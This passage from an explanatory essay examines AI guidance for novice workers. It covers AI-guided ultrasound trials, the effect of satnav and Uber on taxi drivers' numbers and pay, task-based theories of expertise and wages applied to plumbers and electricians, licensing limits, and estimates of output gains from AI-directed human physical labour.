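A nurse starts with a diagram showing where to place the probe and an example of the image to aim for. A meter on the screen rises as the probe gets closer to the right position. Once the model recognises the view, the screen also shows how to move the probe, such as by rotating it slowly counter-clockwise. The guidance updates ten times a second, so the nurse sees almost at once whether a movement helped.

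When the meter stays above a set level for two seconds, the software saves a clip of up to four seconds. After two minutes without success, it offers the best two seconds so far. The developers set the level high because they preferred missing a good clip to saving a bad one. Nurses used the two-second fallback in a high proportion of examinations, and most of those clips were still good enough for diagnosis.

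### Eight nurses and 240 patients

In the trial by Narang and colleagues, eight nurses without ultrasound experience each scanned 30 hospital patients after an hour of teaching and nine practice scans. Five cardiologists then decided by majority whether each scan was good enough for a series of judgements about the heart.

*Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography* (Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar trial of HeartFocus, made by the French company DESKi. Eight other nurses scanned 240 patients in Bordeaux and New York after half a day of training and practice on up to nine patients. Experts scanned the same patients without guidance. The table shows the share of scans that were good enough for each judgement.

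| Judgement | Nurses, Narang and colleagues | Nurses, Trost and colleagues | Experts, Trost and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the left ventricle (main pumping chamber) | 98.8% | 100% | 100% |
| How well the left ventricle pumps | 98.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Fluid around the heart | 98.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Size of the right ventricle | 92.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Aortic valve | 91.7% | 98.8% | 100% |
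| Tricuspid valve | 83.3% | 95.4% | 99.2% |
| Size of the inferior vena cava (a large vein) | 57.5% | 78.3% | 98.3% |

The nurses did nearly as well as the experts on most judgements, but much worse on the vein. HeartFocus may not be better than the older system, because fewer of the patients in its trial were obese (21%, compared with 33%). In the earlier trial, nurses' scans were good enough to judge the tricuspid valve in 98% of patients with a body mass index under 25, but in only 70% of those at 30 or above.

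Several of the people who ran the HeartFocus trial work for DESKi. They report that 99.7% of the clips the software saved automatically were of diagnostic quality, compared with 40.5% of those the nurses recorded manually. Nurses probably recorded manually when a patient was hard to scan, so the software's advantage in recognising a good picture is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

A scan can be good enough to read and still lead to the wrong conclusion. Narang and colleagues compared cardiologists' readings of the nurses' scans with their readings of sonographers' scans of the same patients. The readings agreed on the size of the left ventricle in 95.7% of patients. But most patients had a normal or borderline ventricle, so answering "normal" every time would have matched the readings of the sonographers' scans in 88% of patients.

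The sonographers' scans showed an enlarged left ventricle in 27 patients, and the nurses' scans showed it in only 19 of them (70%). The sonographers' scans showed a weakly pumping ventricle in 42 patients, and the nurses' scans showed it in 37 of them (88%). Two sonographers would sometimes produce different readings too, so the nurses' scans may not have caused every disagreement.

### Lung scans compared with experts' scans

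Caption Health later adapted its approach to the lungs, where doctors look for signs of fluid in people who are short of breath. *Artificial intelligence–guided lung ultrasound by nonexperts* (Baloescu, Bailitz and Cheema, 2025) tested this version on 176 patients. The software labels landmarks in the picture, such as ribs and the lining of the lung, and the operator moves the probe until they match a reference image. A meter again shows the picture's quality, and the software saves good clips automatically.

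Five specialists, who did not know who had taken each scan, judged 98.3% of the guided scans to be of diagnostic quality. Baloescu and colleagues report a difference of 1.7 percentage points from experts working without the software (95% interval −1.6 to 5.0). That interval is consistent with an expert rate of 96.6%, which would put the guided operators slightly ahead, but chance could easily explain so small a difference.

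Four of the guided operators were doctors with lung ultrasound experience, and they took 38 of the scans. The others were nurses, medical assistants, a phlebotomist and a pharmacy technician, each with 2.5 hours of supervised practice. Even if all three failed scans were theirs, they succeeded 97.8% of the time, so including the doctors hardly affects the result.

However, AuntMinnie's *AI guidance leads to better LUS image acquisition by novice users* reports that a guided scan took them 18 minutes on average, compared with 10.8 for the doctors.

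### With and without guidance

These trials don't measure uplift, because no novices scanned patients without the software. Kumar and colleagues came closer to measuring it at Stanford, with 38 doctors in training who had not taken the hospital's ultrasound course. Everyone received the same handheld scanner for two weeks, and half the scanners had guidance software from UltraSight. Both groups used the scanners about five times on average.

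The 33 doctors who completed the trial then scanned the same person with a different make of scanner, apparently without guidance. Those who had practised with guidance took a median of 151 seconds to collect five views, compared with 267 seconds for the others. Before the two weeks, the medians had been 239 and 264 seconds. The guided doctors therefore seem to have learned something from the guidance that they kept when they changed machines.

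The evidence on picture quality is weaker. The guidance group finished with a median score of 15 out of 25 and the other group with 11, but the guidance group had started ahead, 13 to 11. The person they scanned was also easy to image, so the trial doesn't show how much guidance helps with difficult patients.

### Lower success in rural clinics

The same Caption Health software performed much worse in rural Australia. *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound* (Wright, Soh and colleagues, 2026) reports on 181 patients in two towns and four remote communities. The operators were six nurses, two doctors and two Aboriginal health workers, none of whom had taken heart scans before.

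Pictures taken beside the breastbone were good enough in 72% of patients, and those taken from near the tip of the heart in 55%. In 81 scans (45%), the pictures from both positions met the standard. The doctors took 110 of the 181 scans and succeeded more often, so the rate for nurses and health workers was probably below 45%.

The results were lower than in the hospital trials partly because the scoring differed. The hospital trials scored whether a scan was good enough for each judgement separately, while Wright and colleagues required good pictures in at least half the views from each position. The rural operators also had no cardiology department on site, and trainers helped mainly when a clinic asked.

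Practice may help. Wright and colleagues found that scans after an operator's first ten were more likely to be complete, but this link disappeared when they allowed for differences between operators, possibly because a few skilled people took most of the later scans. In the trial by Narang and colleagues, the nurses' last ten scans were no better than their first ten, although most of their results were too close to 100% to show improvement.

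Wright and colleagues conclude that the software suits occasional use when no sonographer is available, rather than replacing sonographers routinely. It also doesn't guide Doppler imaging, which shows blood flow and helps doctors find leaking valves.

Very short training may also cause failure. Wright and colleagues list a 2024 study in which 42 staff in a neurological intensive care unit had a ten-minute introduction and took a median of two scans each. Only 28% to 53% of the pictures were interpretable, depending on the view, though patients this ill are also hard to scan. Even so, 37% of the scans changed the patient's treatment.

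There seem to be no published figures on how many clinics use these tools. American regulators have cleared UltraSight's software for sale, but much of the documented use outside hospitals is still in research projects. One such project is training practice nurses across Australia, and in its early results picture quality rose with structured training, according to *Practice nurses screening for heart failure in Australian primary care*, a page by the software company Us2.ai.

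It is also unclear how much patients benefit. *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, a 2026 review, notes that most studies measure whether experts find the pictures adequate. The rural scans are part of AGILE-Echo, a larger randomised trial of guided scanning that plans to enrol 612 people. The trial was still recruiting in October 2025, according to Decentrialz's *Use of Artificial Intelligence-Guided Echocardiography to assIst cardiovascuLar Patient managEment*.

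### Who reads the scan

In the nurse trials, the software helped nurses take the images, and cardiologists interpreted them. Newer systems also do some of the interpreting. Yesil (2026), in *AI Guides Novices to Spot Aortic Stenosis*, describes a trial led by the Mayo Clinic in which nurses and medical assistants accurately flagged severe narrowing of the aortic valve using guided handheld scanners.

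Hodson (2026), in *Peer-Reviewed Study*, reports results announced by UltraSight. Students scanned 496 patients after four hours of training, and software interpreted the images. Under the proposed workflow, a doctor would check only the abnormal or unreadable scans, 15.1% of the total. About 420 patients would receive a result that no doctor had checked, so the software's rate of missed disease would matter much more than in the nurse trials.

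Other hospitals may keep a doctor on every heart scan but shorten the doctor's work. *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time* (Buzby, 2026) describes a trial in which cardiologists checked draft reports and could not tell which ones came from AI.

### What a household repair lacks

Guided scanning is a narrow task with immediate feedback, a clear measure of success and, in most trials, a doctor to read the result. Few household repairs have all of these features. No scanning trial has removed them one at a time, so how much each contributes is a matter of judgement.

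The heart software guides nurses to ten particular views of the heart, which is in about the same place in nearly every patient, whereas iFixit's repair library covers some 71,000 devices. A few repairs are just as narrow, such as replacing the battery in one popular phone, and a company could record technicians doing that thousands of times. It would have far less reason to record repairs of an obscure heat pump.

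Immediate feedback from the instrument is probably the most important condition. Every movement of the probe changes the picture, which the software uses to work out the next correction. A headset assistant has to infer from video what someone's hands are doing, which current models do badly. In most repairs nothing measures the work as it happens. There is no reading of how tight a screw is, and a repaired tap can't be tested until the water is back on.

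Tools can supply some of this feedback. A torque wrench clicks at the right tightness, and a multimeter shows a voltage as soon as its probes touch the contacts. An assistant connected to a multimeter could respond to a measurement instead of a photograph. It would still have to select which measurement to request, whereas the heart software always follows the same list of views.

The developers could train the meter because they had a clear measure of success. In 97% of cases, all five cardiologists agreed on whether a nurse's scan was good enough to judge the left ventricle's size, though for the right ventricle the figure was only 60%. Some repairs have a measure just as clear, such as whether a tap still drips. Others are harder to judge, since a boiler that heats the house may still be leaking carbon monoxide.

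The doctor's review is the part of this arrangement that household repairs most often lack. A cardiologist can reject a poor scan and ask for another, and the first attempt does the patient no physical harm. A homeowner who strips a screw thread can't simply repeat the step. A technician could inspect the finished job by video, but a repair often hides the parts that matter, whereas the saved clips of a heart scan contain the pictures a cardiologist needs.

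## Taxi drivers with navigation software, and what cheap guidance does to experts

The heart-scan trials show what nurses can do with guidance, but not how it would affect sonographers' jobs and pay. Guidance has a longer record in taxi driving. A good driver's expertise used to include a memorized map of the city, but since the mid-2000s a cheap satellite navigation device, or satnav, has been able to supply much of that knowledge.

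### London's street examination

London has tested its taxi drivers on the city's streets since 1865. Candidates for the test, called the Knowledge, learn 320 routes, the streets within six miles of Charing Cross and 6,000 points of interest, such as pubs and theatres. According to Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, candidates took 5.25 years on average to pass in 2020 and 3 years in 2025, after TfL streamlined the process. TfL (2025) says the streamlining has attracted new applicants.

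The city also licenses private-hire drivers, including those who work for Uber. They can only take passengers who have booked, while taxi drivers can also pick people up on the street. Private-hire drivers have to be able to read a map, but they don't have to remember it as taxi drivers do. TfL's *PHV driver handbook* (2024) requires private-hire applicants to pass a much lighter map test, which includes planning a route on a digital map, according to TfL's *Topographical Assessment Guidelines*.

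The table gives the number of licensed drivers, from TfL's *Licensing information* (2025).

| Year | Taxi drivers | Private-hire drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 2009/10 | 24,914 | 59,191 |
| 2013/14 | 25,538 | 65,656 |
| 2016/17 | 24,487 | 117,712 |
| 2019/20 | 22,337 | 111,766 |
| 2024/25 | 16,676 | 106,468 |

From 2013/14 to 2024/25, the number of taxi drivers fell by 35% and the number of private-hire drivers rose by 62%, while their combined total grew by 35%. The gap has widened since. TaxiPoint's *Is there light at the end of the tunnel?* (2026) reports 15,938 taxi drivers in May 2026, and its *TfL licensed London private hire driver numbers surge past 110,000* (2026) reports 110,668 private-hire drivers in July.

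Satnavs alone can't explain this. They were already common by 2013/14, and the number of taxi drivers rose slightly until then. The surge in private hire came after Uber reached London in 2012. Newcomers with a satnav could find an address but still needed passengers, which the booking apps supplied. The Greater London Authority's *Taxi & Private Hire plans in the spotlight* (2025) also lists the cost of buying and running a taxi, and the Knowledge itself, as causes. TaxiPoint adds the pandemic and an ageing workforce.

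The number of taxi drivers fell by only 4% in the three years when private hire grew by 79%. Much of the later decline seems to come from a shortage of newcomers. In one week of April 2025, for example, TfL issued two new taxi driver licences while the total fell by 31. The Knowledge takes several years of study, which is a lot to ask of somebody who can start driving for an app much sooner. Even so, applications to do the Knowledge rose from 440 in 2022 to 742 in the first eleven months of 2025.

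### Help for the weaker drivers

Guidance may help some drivers more than others. Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *AI, Skill, and Productivity*, measured this with 520 taxi drivers in Yokohama, Japan. The software, AI Navi, predicts where passengers are likely to be and suggests a route for an empty taxi, rather than directing the driver to an address. Finding passengers was a valuable skill because the drivers spent 58% of their working time looking for them and their pay depended on fares.

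Drivers could use AI Navi free for 29 days in December 2019. They tended to turn it on when passengers were scarce, so searches with it lasted longer on average (15.6 minutes) than searches without it (11.7 minutes). To allow for this, Kanazawa and colleagues compared each driver's searches with and without the software under similar conditions. In simplified form, their model was

log(search time) = α × (software on) + driver + district + hour + chance.

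The driver, district and hour terms control for differences between good and bad drivers, busy and quiet areas, and busy and quiet times. The coefficient α is then roughly the proportional change in search time when the software is on. The estimate was −0.051, a 5% reduction, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 9%.

The least skilled third of drivers, judged by their search times in the previous two months, cut their search time by 7.4%. The middle third cut it by 6.1%, and the top third by almost nothing. The more skilled half followed 64% of the suggested routes and the less skilled half 62%, so ignoring the suggestions doesn't explain why the best drivers gained so little. They probably already knew where to look.

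AI Navi closed only about 14% of the gap between the top and bottom thirds of drivers. Finding passengers also takes skills that the software didn't help with, such as stopping at the front of the queue at a red light, where people can see the taxi.

The drivers had the software on in only 5% of searches, and 61% of them never tried it. A less skilled driver who used it that rarely, and saved 7% of the time on each search with it, would save about 0.4% of total search time over the month. Kanazawa and colleagues suggest that drivers may not have noticed the benefit, which was less than a minute per search. They also warn that if every taxi used the software, drivers might just take passengers from one another.

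In the University of Tokyo's *AI narrows the productivity gap* (2025), Yasutora Watanabe, one of the researchers, calls the navigation software a "deskilling" technology because it reduces the advantage of being skilled. The better drivers did not get worse at their jobs, but they could still earn less if pay depends on being better than others.

Conversational advice can have a similar effect. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their employer gradually introduced an AI assistant. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents worked faster and better, while the most experienced and skilled worked slightly faster but with a small drop in quality. In a 2023 version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the gain for novices at 34%.

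This is better evidence than the Yokohama study of what a chatbot can do for people at work, since the sample was ten times as large and the tool gave advice in words. But support agents work almost entirely in words, so they can type good advice straight into a reply, while a plumber who gets equally good advice still has to do the physical work, such as cutting the pipe.

### Drivers' pay after Uber arrived

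Neither experiment lasted long enough, or reached enough of the market, to show what happens to pay when many newcomers enter. Uber's spread across American cities provides some evidence. *Drivers of disruption?* (Berger, Chen and Frey, 2018) compared changes in cities after Uber arrived with those over the same period in cities it had not reached. Existing taxi drivers' earnings fell by about 10% relative to those elsewhere, and Uber had no significant effect on how much they worked.

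In the 2017 working paper, which used survey data from the 50 largest metropolitan areas, Berger and colleagues estimated that hourly earnings fell by up to 10% among drivers who worked for an employer. When they allowed each city its own trend, the estimated fall shrank to about 8% and was no longer statistically significant. Self-employed drivers' hourly earnings seemed to rise by up to 10%, but that could also be due to chance.

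The same paper is often cited for a rise in employment of almost 50% among self-employed drivers, but that estimate was not statistically significant. Across all taxi drivers, it estimated that total hours worked rose by 8 to 10%, with a 95% interval from a fall of about 6% to a rise of 28%, so Uber could have reduced total taxi work slightly or increased it substantially. Daniels, who also used Uber's gradual spread to estimate its effect, found that employment among taxi drivers fell by 8.7%. That study covered the formal sector, so it may have missed many of the self-employed newcomers.

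*Driving the Gig Economy* (Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2024) points out the bigger problem that estimates for employed drivers leave out most of the people who were already driving. In 2010 the American taxi and limousine industry had about 42,000 employed drivers and 163,000 self-employed ones. Estimates for all drivers include the self-employed, but they mix existing drivers with newcomers.

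Abraham and colleagues instead used tax records to follow individuals who were driving before Uber came. Four years after its arrival, in cities with no cap on taxi numbers, drivers who had earned less than $12,000 a year were 6.6 percentage points more likely to quit in a given year. Those who had earned more were no more likely to quit, but they made about $1,200 a year less from driving than they otherwise would have, a loss of almost 7%. Existing drivers in these cities may also have driven roughly 80 more miles a week, judging by the expenses they claimed, although Abraham and colleagues regard that figure as only suggestive.

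The number of self-employed drivers more than tripled between 2013 and 2016. The newcomers were younger and more often women, and by 2016 three quarters of them also earned wages from another job. The study based on tax records is the most reliable of the three, and it supports the general finding of Berger and colleagues that many people entered the trade and those already in it earned somewhat less.

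Navigation software was only one of the things that made it easier to become a driver. Uber also found passengers, handled payment and let people drive their own cars for a few hours a week. The American studies measure the effects of easier entry to the job, which can't all be attributed to navigation software.

### Which tasks the machine takes

Cheap guidance can raise or lower experts' pay, depending on which tasks it takes over. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, the economists Autor and Thompson treat each job as a bundle of tasks, some of which need expertise while others need only common skills. If a machine takes over the simple tasks, the remaining work is harder on average, so fewer people can do it and they are paid more. If it takes over the expert tasks, more people can do the remaining work, so employment grows and wages fall.

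Their main example is two office jobs that computers changed greatly. Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic and left clerks with the difficult reconciliations. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% and their number fell by 32% over a period that MIT Sloan gives as 1980 to 2018. Inventory clerks used to track stock and calculate prices, but scanners and software now do this, so the clerks mostly count items and stock shelves. Their wages fell by 13% and their number rose by 175%.

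If hours per worker stayed the same, multiplying the change in pay by the change in the number of workers shows that total pay fell by about 5% for accounting clerks (1.39 × 0.68 = 0.95) but more than doubled for inventory clerks (0.87 × 2.75 = 2.39). Accounting clerks who kept their jobs did well even though their occupation shrank, while individual inventory clerks did badly even though theirs grew.

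Online shopping must have created many of the new inventory jobs, so easier entry doesn't explain the full 175%. But if rising demand had been the only cause, employers would have competed for clerks and wages should have gone up. The fall in wages suggests that the supply of people able to do the job grew faster than demand.

Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measured expertise by the vocabulary in descriptions of each task, assuming that expert tasks need rarer and more specialised words. When an occupation's expertise rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much occupations typically differ), its wages rose by 18% and its employment fell.

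A job that loses tasks tends to lose both workers and pay because there is less work to do. This effect is separate from that of expertise and can add to it or offset it.

The vocabulary measure is less reliable for manual trades, because a task that depends on tacit knowledge may take years to learn and still be described in plain words. "Tighten the joint" contains no rare words, but a novice can easily do it badly. The measure may therefore understate how much expertise remains in a plumber's job after software takes over the parts that people can describe.

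Taxi driving resembles the inventory clerks' case. Satnavs took over the expert task of knowing the way and left the driving, which most adults can already do. London's taxi drivers fit this pattern less well, because their numbers fell. This happened because the licensing system kept the full examination for taxis, so newcomers went into private hire instead.

### Plumbers, electricians and mechanics

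Autor and Thompson use a plumber to illustrate a job as a bundle of tasks. Besides fixing pipes, a plumber diagnoses faults, estimates costs, orders supplies, schedules appointments and explains problems to customers. A chatbot could help with all of these except fixing the pipes. Some are simple office work and others require expertise, so the theory doesn't give a single prediction.

Suppose we score expertise from 0 to 10 and a plumber's job has three equal parts: paperwork (2), diagnosis (8) and pipework (7). The average is 5.7. If software does only the paperwork, the average for the remaining work rises to 7.5, and by this reasoning plumbers become scarcer and better paid. If it does only the diagnosis, the average falls to 4.5, which should bring in newcomers and push pay down.

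The average can mislead because a newcomer who can't do pipework still can't do the job, however good the software's diagnosis. Taxi driving was unusually easy to enter once satnavs existed because almost every applicant could already drive, but few people can already solder a joint in a cramped cupboard or wire a consumer unit. In the biology trial, most people who had a workable plan for the DNA task still failed at it. Tradespeople also do some diagnosis by hand, such as reaching the right part with a meter or feeling a worn bearing.

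A lack of tools and access also keeps newcomers out. Someone who needs a pipe press or a flue gas analyser once has little reason to buy one, while a professional can spread the cost over hundreds of jobs. A chatbot can't open a locked meter room in a block of flats, lift a boiler onto a wall, hold a ladder or come back the next week to fix a leaking joint.

Mechanics may be more exposed to competition from chatbots than plumbers. Modern cars record fault codes, which an owner can retrieve with a cheap reader and give to a chatbot, so much of the diagnosis can take place in text. An electrician who mostly installs new circuits in houses is less exposed, because the expensive part of the job is running cable through walls.

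Guidance can also help customers do tradespeople's work themselves. If householders learn to fix their own dripping taps, plumbers lose some of their easiest work and spend more of their time on difficult jobs. In Autor and Thompson's terms, the average job then requires more expertise, so there might be fewer plumbers, but each might charge more per hour. Householders' failed attempts would also create extra work for professionals, as they already do.

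I therefore think the theory suggests that good advice on diagnosis should narrow the gap between new and experienced plumbers, as the software did for taxi drivers in Yokohama. It should do much less to turn an office worker into a plumber.

### Tradespeople who use assistants themselves

Professionals can use the same chatbots as their customers, and companies have begun to sell professional versions, such as iFixit's FixBot Pro. The largest plan lets a company rebrand FixBot and build it into its own software, so a technician or customer might use it without knowing. iFixit lists the plans' features and limits but not how many firms have bought one, so the plans are evidence that iFixit expects a market, but not that use is widespread.

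Experts can consult an assistant when they are stumped, as the moderator on iFixit's forum did, and judge which suggestion to try first, as the mechanic with the Honda Civic did. In the call centre, the least skilled workers gained most, perhaps because the suggestions were usually good enough to send. Repair advice is less reliable, and experts are better at spotting bad suggestions, so they might gain more than apprentices until accuracy improves. A trial could test this by giving an assistant to plumbers or mechanics with different amounts of experience and timing their repairs.

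Workers won't necessarily use a helpful tool just because they have it. The less skilled drivers in Yokohama stood to gain from AI Navi, but they left it off most of the time. The call-centre agents already worked at a screen, but a plumber with wet hands has to stop work to type a question.

### Work the law reserves

Some limits, such as Queensland's rule on electrical work, remain even when advice improves. Even if Bunnings' chatbot had given its customer perfect instructions for replacing the plug on an extension cord, doing the work without a licence would still have been illegal.

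In Britain, by contrast, the Gas Safety (Installation and Use) Regulations 1998 require anyone who works on a gas fitting to be competent, and anyone who does so as a business to be on the Gas Safe Register as well. A householder working unpaid on their own boiler doesn't have to register but does have to be competent, and following a chatbot's instructions would be a weak defence if something went wrong. Somebody who learned to fit boilers from a chatbot could not legally sell the service.

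Part of a professional's fee pays for someone to be liable for the result, and a person who follows free advice generally takes on that risk. The man in the HSE case would still have been unregistered if a chatbot had guided him through the job.

Licensing rules can change when technology makes part of an exam pointless. According to Smulian in Local Government Lawyer, officers at Bristol City Council recommended dropping the street-knowledge questions for private-hire drivers because nearly all of them use satnavs. Only 8 of the 133 tests taken that year were passes. TaxiPoint reports that Durham dropped its test for private-hire drivers in 2018 and for taxi drivers in 2023.

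Bristol's officers wanted to keep the safety questions and strengthen them. Trade examinations could change in the same way, with less memorising of parts and procedures and more practical testing of safe work. Regulators have good reason to make this change more slowly for gas fitters than for taxi drivers, because bad guidance on a gas joint can kill a family rather than just make a driver late.

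Licences also affect how far cheap guidance can lower pay, because pay falls when newcomers can enter the trade. New York City required Uber drivers to take a 24-hour course, pass an exam and a medical, and use a commercially licensed vehicle. Abraham and colleagues found that each year of Uber's presence raised the rate of entry there by about 53% of the national average rate, compared with 65% in cities that didn't cap taxi numbers. Existing drivers in New York earned slightly more after Uber arrived, but the city differs from the others in too many ways to attribute this entirely to its licence.

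In licensed trades, guidance may first change who does the work under a licence. A firm could send a less experienced worker, guided by a chatbot, to do the routine parts and have a licensed electrician test and certify the result, much as cardiologists read the scans that nurses take. This would work only where the rules allow supervised work and the electrician can still inspect what matters, which is hard once the cables are behind plaster.

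## The proposal that AI direct human physical labour

In AI-directed human labour, people do physical work while an AI system decides each step and tells them what to do. A contractor who sent chatbot-guided novices to do routine wiring would be using it on a small scale. Some researchers expect it to be used on a much larger scale, and argue that it could multiply the output of factories and building sites before robots are good enough to replace the workers.

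### Hands for an AI

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described how AI could direct human physical labour. He said that once AI could do the thinking of the best human experts, such thinking would be abundant but physical labour would be scarce, because manufacturers produce only hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year. But there are billions of people and billions of smartphones, so somebody with no training could wear a phone on a headset while an AI watched through the camera and coached their movements.

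Shulman based his estimate of the gain on incomes. The world average was about $10,000 a year, while skilled workers in rich countries could earn over $100,000. If AI supplied the missing skill, typical productivity might rise five- or tenfold. He called this a "naive view" because it ignores the time needed to build the workers' new tools. He also supposed that hand movements make up about 10% of all work, so a rich country could expand its manual labour tenfold, largely by moving people out of offices. These workers would build the robots that later replaced them.

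Davidson and Hadshar (2025) made the argument most fully in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a "rough research note". They expect physical production to grow in three stages: AI-directed human labour, then factories run entirely by robots, then nanotechnology. AI-directed labour comes first because it needs better AI but not better machines. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, and the AI would use the recordings to advise each person, improve whole factories and coordinate large projects.

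Workers and firms differ widely in how much they produce. The argument is that if much of this difference comes from knowledge and organisation, and an AI can supply both through a phone or headset, then ordinary workers and firms could produce nearly as much as the best ones, and output per worker could rise severalfold.

### Where the tenfold estimate comes from

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that total physical output might rise about tenfold. They multiply three gains.

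| Source of the gain | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2× | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | 3× | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2× | Office workers switch to manual jobs |
| Total | about 10× | 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 |

The figure for workers comes from two studies of how much output varies within a firm. In one, which covered mostly manual jobs, a standard deviation was 20% of average output, so a worker three standard deviations above average produced 1.6 times the average. In the other, such a worker produced 1.9 times the average. If output follows a normal distribution, about one worker in 740 is at least three standard deviations above average. The estimate therefore assumes that AI could bring an ordinary worker to the level of the best in several hundred,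 or slightly beyond.

For firms, Davidson and Hadshar went up only two standard deviations, which gives 1.7 to 3.7 times the average. They chose the lower cut-off because AI would improve planning quickly but equipment much more slowly. They offer no data for the third gain, saying only that it "could easily be another 2X". This third gain raises total output but not output per worker, so they estimate that each manual worker's output would rise about sixfold.

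If the workforce still doubles, the low and high ends of the ranges for workers and firms give totals of 5 and 14. Even the low end may be too high. Some firms are more productive partly because they hire better workers, so multiplying the two gains counts those workers' skill twice. If better workers accounted for a factor of 1.5 in a top firm's threefold lead, the total would fall from 12 to 8.

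Shulman's figure is similar, but it isn't independent support. He compared incomes around the world, while Davidson and Hadshar compared workers and firms, and none of them measured the effect of guidance. Davidson's earlier work on AI and growth also developed from Shulman's, as Shulman mentions in the interview.

### How much skill fits into words

Researchers have measured much smaller gains from guidance at work, such as 15% for the customer-support agents. Among Yokohama's taxi drivers, the software closed about 14% of the productivity gap. If guidance closed 14% of the gap between an average manual worker and the best, output would rise by 8 to 13%. An assistant that helped with more of the job might raise output further.

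Davidson and Hadshar assume far more capable AI than the systems in those studies. The live assistants that miss mistakes and speak at the wrong moment may just be early versions. Better AI is less certain to overcome the limits of language. Guided nurses took heart scans nearly as good as those of experts, but 153 novices in a biology laboratory gained no clear benefit from chatbots. In an opinion article, *AI manufacturing must start with workers*, Holmes (2026) argues that a searchable manual cannot hold everything an experienced worker knows. For example, when a machine keeps breaking down, AI can collect the old maintenance notes, but the operator still has to check whether they fit the machine's current condition.

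Guided novices can also do good work but do it slowly. In the lung-ultrasound trial, they took good pictures but completed only about 60% as many scans per hour as doctors using the same software. A novice bricklayer with a perfect coach would also be slow, because speed comes from thousands of repetitions, which coaching can't replace.

Shulman's 10% figure suggests a way round this, since workers might save more time on thinking than they lose on clumsy movements. Let h be the share of working time spent on hand movements, and w the share of the remaining time that a worker still needs when AI does the thinking. Output per worker then rises by a factor of

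1 / (h + (1 − h)w).

If h is 10% and AI removes all the other time, the gain is tenfold. If half of the other time remains, the gain is 1.8-fold. Much of it would probably remain, because people also walk to fetch parts, wait for machines to finish and listen to instructions.

### What surrounds the worker

Income is a poor measure of how much knowledge a worker lacks. People who move from a poor country to a rich one often earn several times as much for similar work soon after they arrive, although their skills have hardly changed. They gain better machines, reliable electricity, good roads, courts that enforce contracts, and better-run employers. AI might improve management, but instructions through a headset can't replace missing machinery or electricity.

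Shulman makes a related point in a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. The world now does billions of times as much arithmetic as it did when people calculated by hand for a living, but the value of that arithmetic has not risen a billionfold, because the other inputs used with it did not grow as fast. He expects doubling the number of workers to double output only after there has been time to add machines and buildings.

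A standard production function gives a rough idea of how much this matters:

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

Here Y is output, K is machines and buildings, L is labour adjusted for skill, and A reflects how well firms combine them. Under Davidson and Hadshar's estimates, A would triple and L would quadruple, because there would be twice as many workers and each would be twice as productive. If K also quadrupled, output would rise 12-fold. If K stayed the same, output would rise about 7.6-fold (3 × 4^(2/3)).

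Most of the remaining gain depends on the tripling of A. Without it, output would rise only 2.5-fold. The gap between firms is therefore the most important part of the estimate, but it is hard to interpret because a top firm may have newer equipment, a better location, or a brand that lets it charge more for the same goods. An AI manager could copy the firm's schedules and methods but not these advantages.

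The formula also assumes that extra workers can manage with fewer machines each. Where one machine needs one operator, a second operator adds output only by working a different shift. According to an appendix to the web version, Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the page prints billions, evidently by mistake). At that ratio, ten times the output would need $54 trillion of capital. The appendix suggests that AI control might make capital two to four times as productive. Manufacturers would then need 2.5 to 5 times their current capital to produce ten times the output, and a new factory currently takes one to two years to build.

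### When parts and materials run short

A novice with AI guidance but no replacement valve has to wait for one, just as a plumber does. If guidance spread quickly, millions of newly capable workers would want parts, tools and materials at once, and prices would rise before suppliers could expand.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) modelled a similar rush using American data on what each of 71 sectors buys from the others. He assumed that AI could do all human cognitive work and control robots. In his model, investors would compete for machinery and construction workers, prices of physical goods would rise at first, and underused factories would increase production. The machine tools needed to build robots would be scarce. Overall production would take several years to double, and electricity generation would take about four years.

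A tenfold increase takes more than three doublings, so on these figures Davidson and Hadshar's gain could not arrive as fast as people could download an app. Binder's model may underestimate the speed of growth here, because it assumes 2017 production methods and leaves out any improvement from better guidance. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that human adaptability and regulation would slow the gain.

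They doubt that raw materials would set a firm limit, because industries have historically found substitutes, used less or improved their mining. Binder agrees, and adds that mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its costs would do little to slow growth. These are good replies to the claim that growth must stop, but they don't address delays such as a factory's two-year wait for a machine tool.

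Binder also gives a reason to think that the period of AI-directed human labour would be short. He argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, and that fairly simple hardware would be enough. An AI that can guide a stranger's hands from a video feed would indeed have many of the skills needed to move a mechanical hand. But manufacturers would still have to build the robots. Binder expects production to grow from almost nothing to tens of millions of robots within a few years, so human physical labour would stay valuable for at least that long.

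### Warehouses and drive-throughs

Software has directed some warehouse workers by voice for decades. In this system, called voice picking, a headset tells the worker which aisle and shelf to go to. The worker reads out a check number printed on the shelf, and if it is right, the software says how many items to take. The worker confirms the quantity and hears the next location. A newcomer can start without knowing the building or the products, because the software plans the route and detects a wrong shelf before the worker takes anything from it.

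This shows that step-by-step direction can work on a large scale without advanced AI. It works because the company has numbered every shelf and reduced the job to a few repeated movements, whereas someone repairing a washing machine has no check numbers on the pipes behind it.

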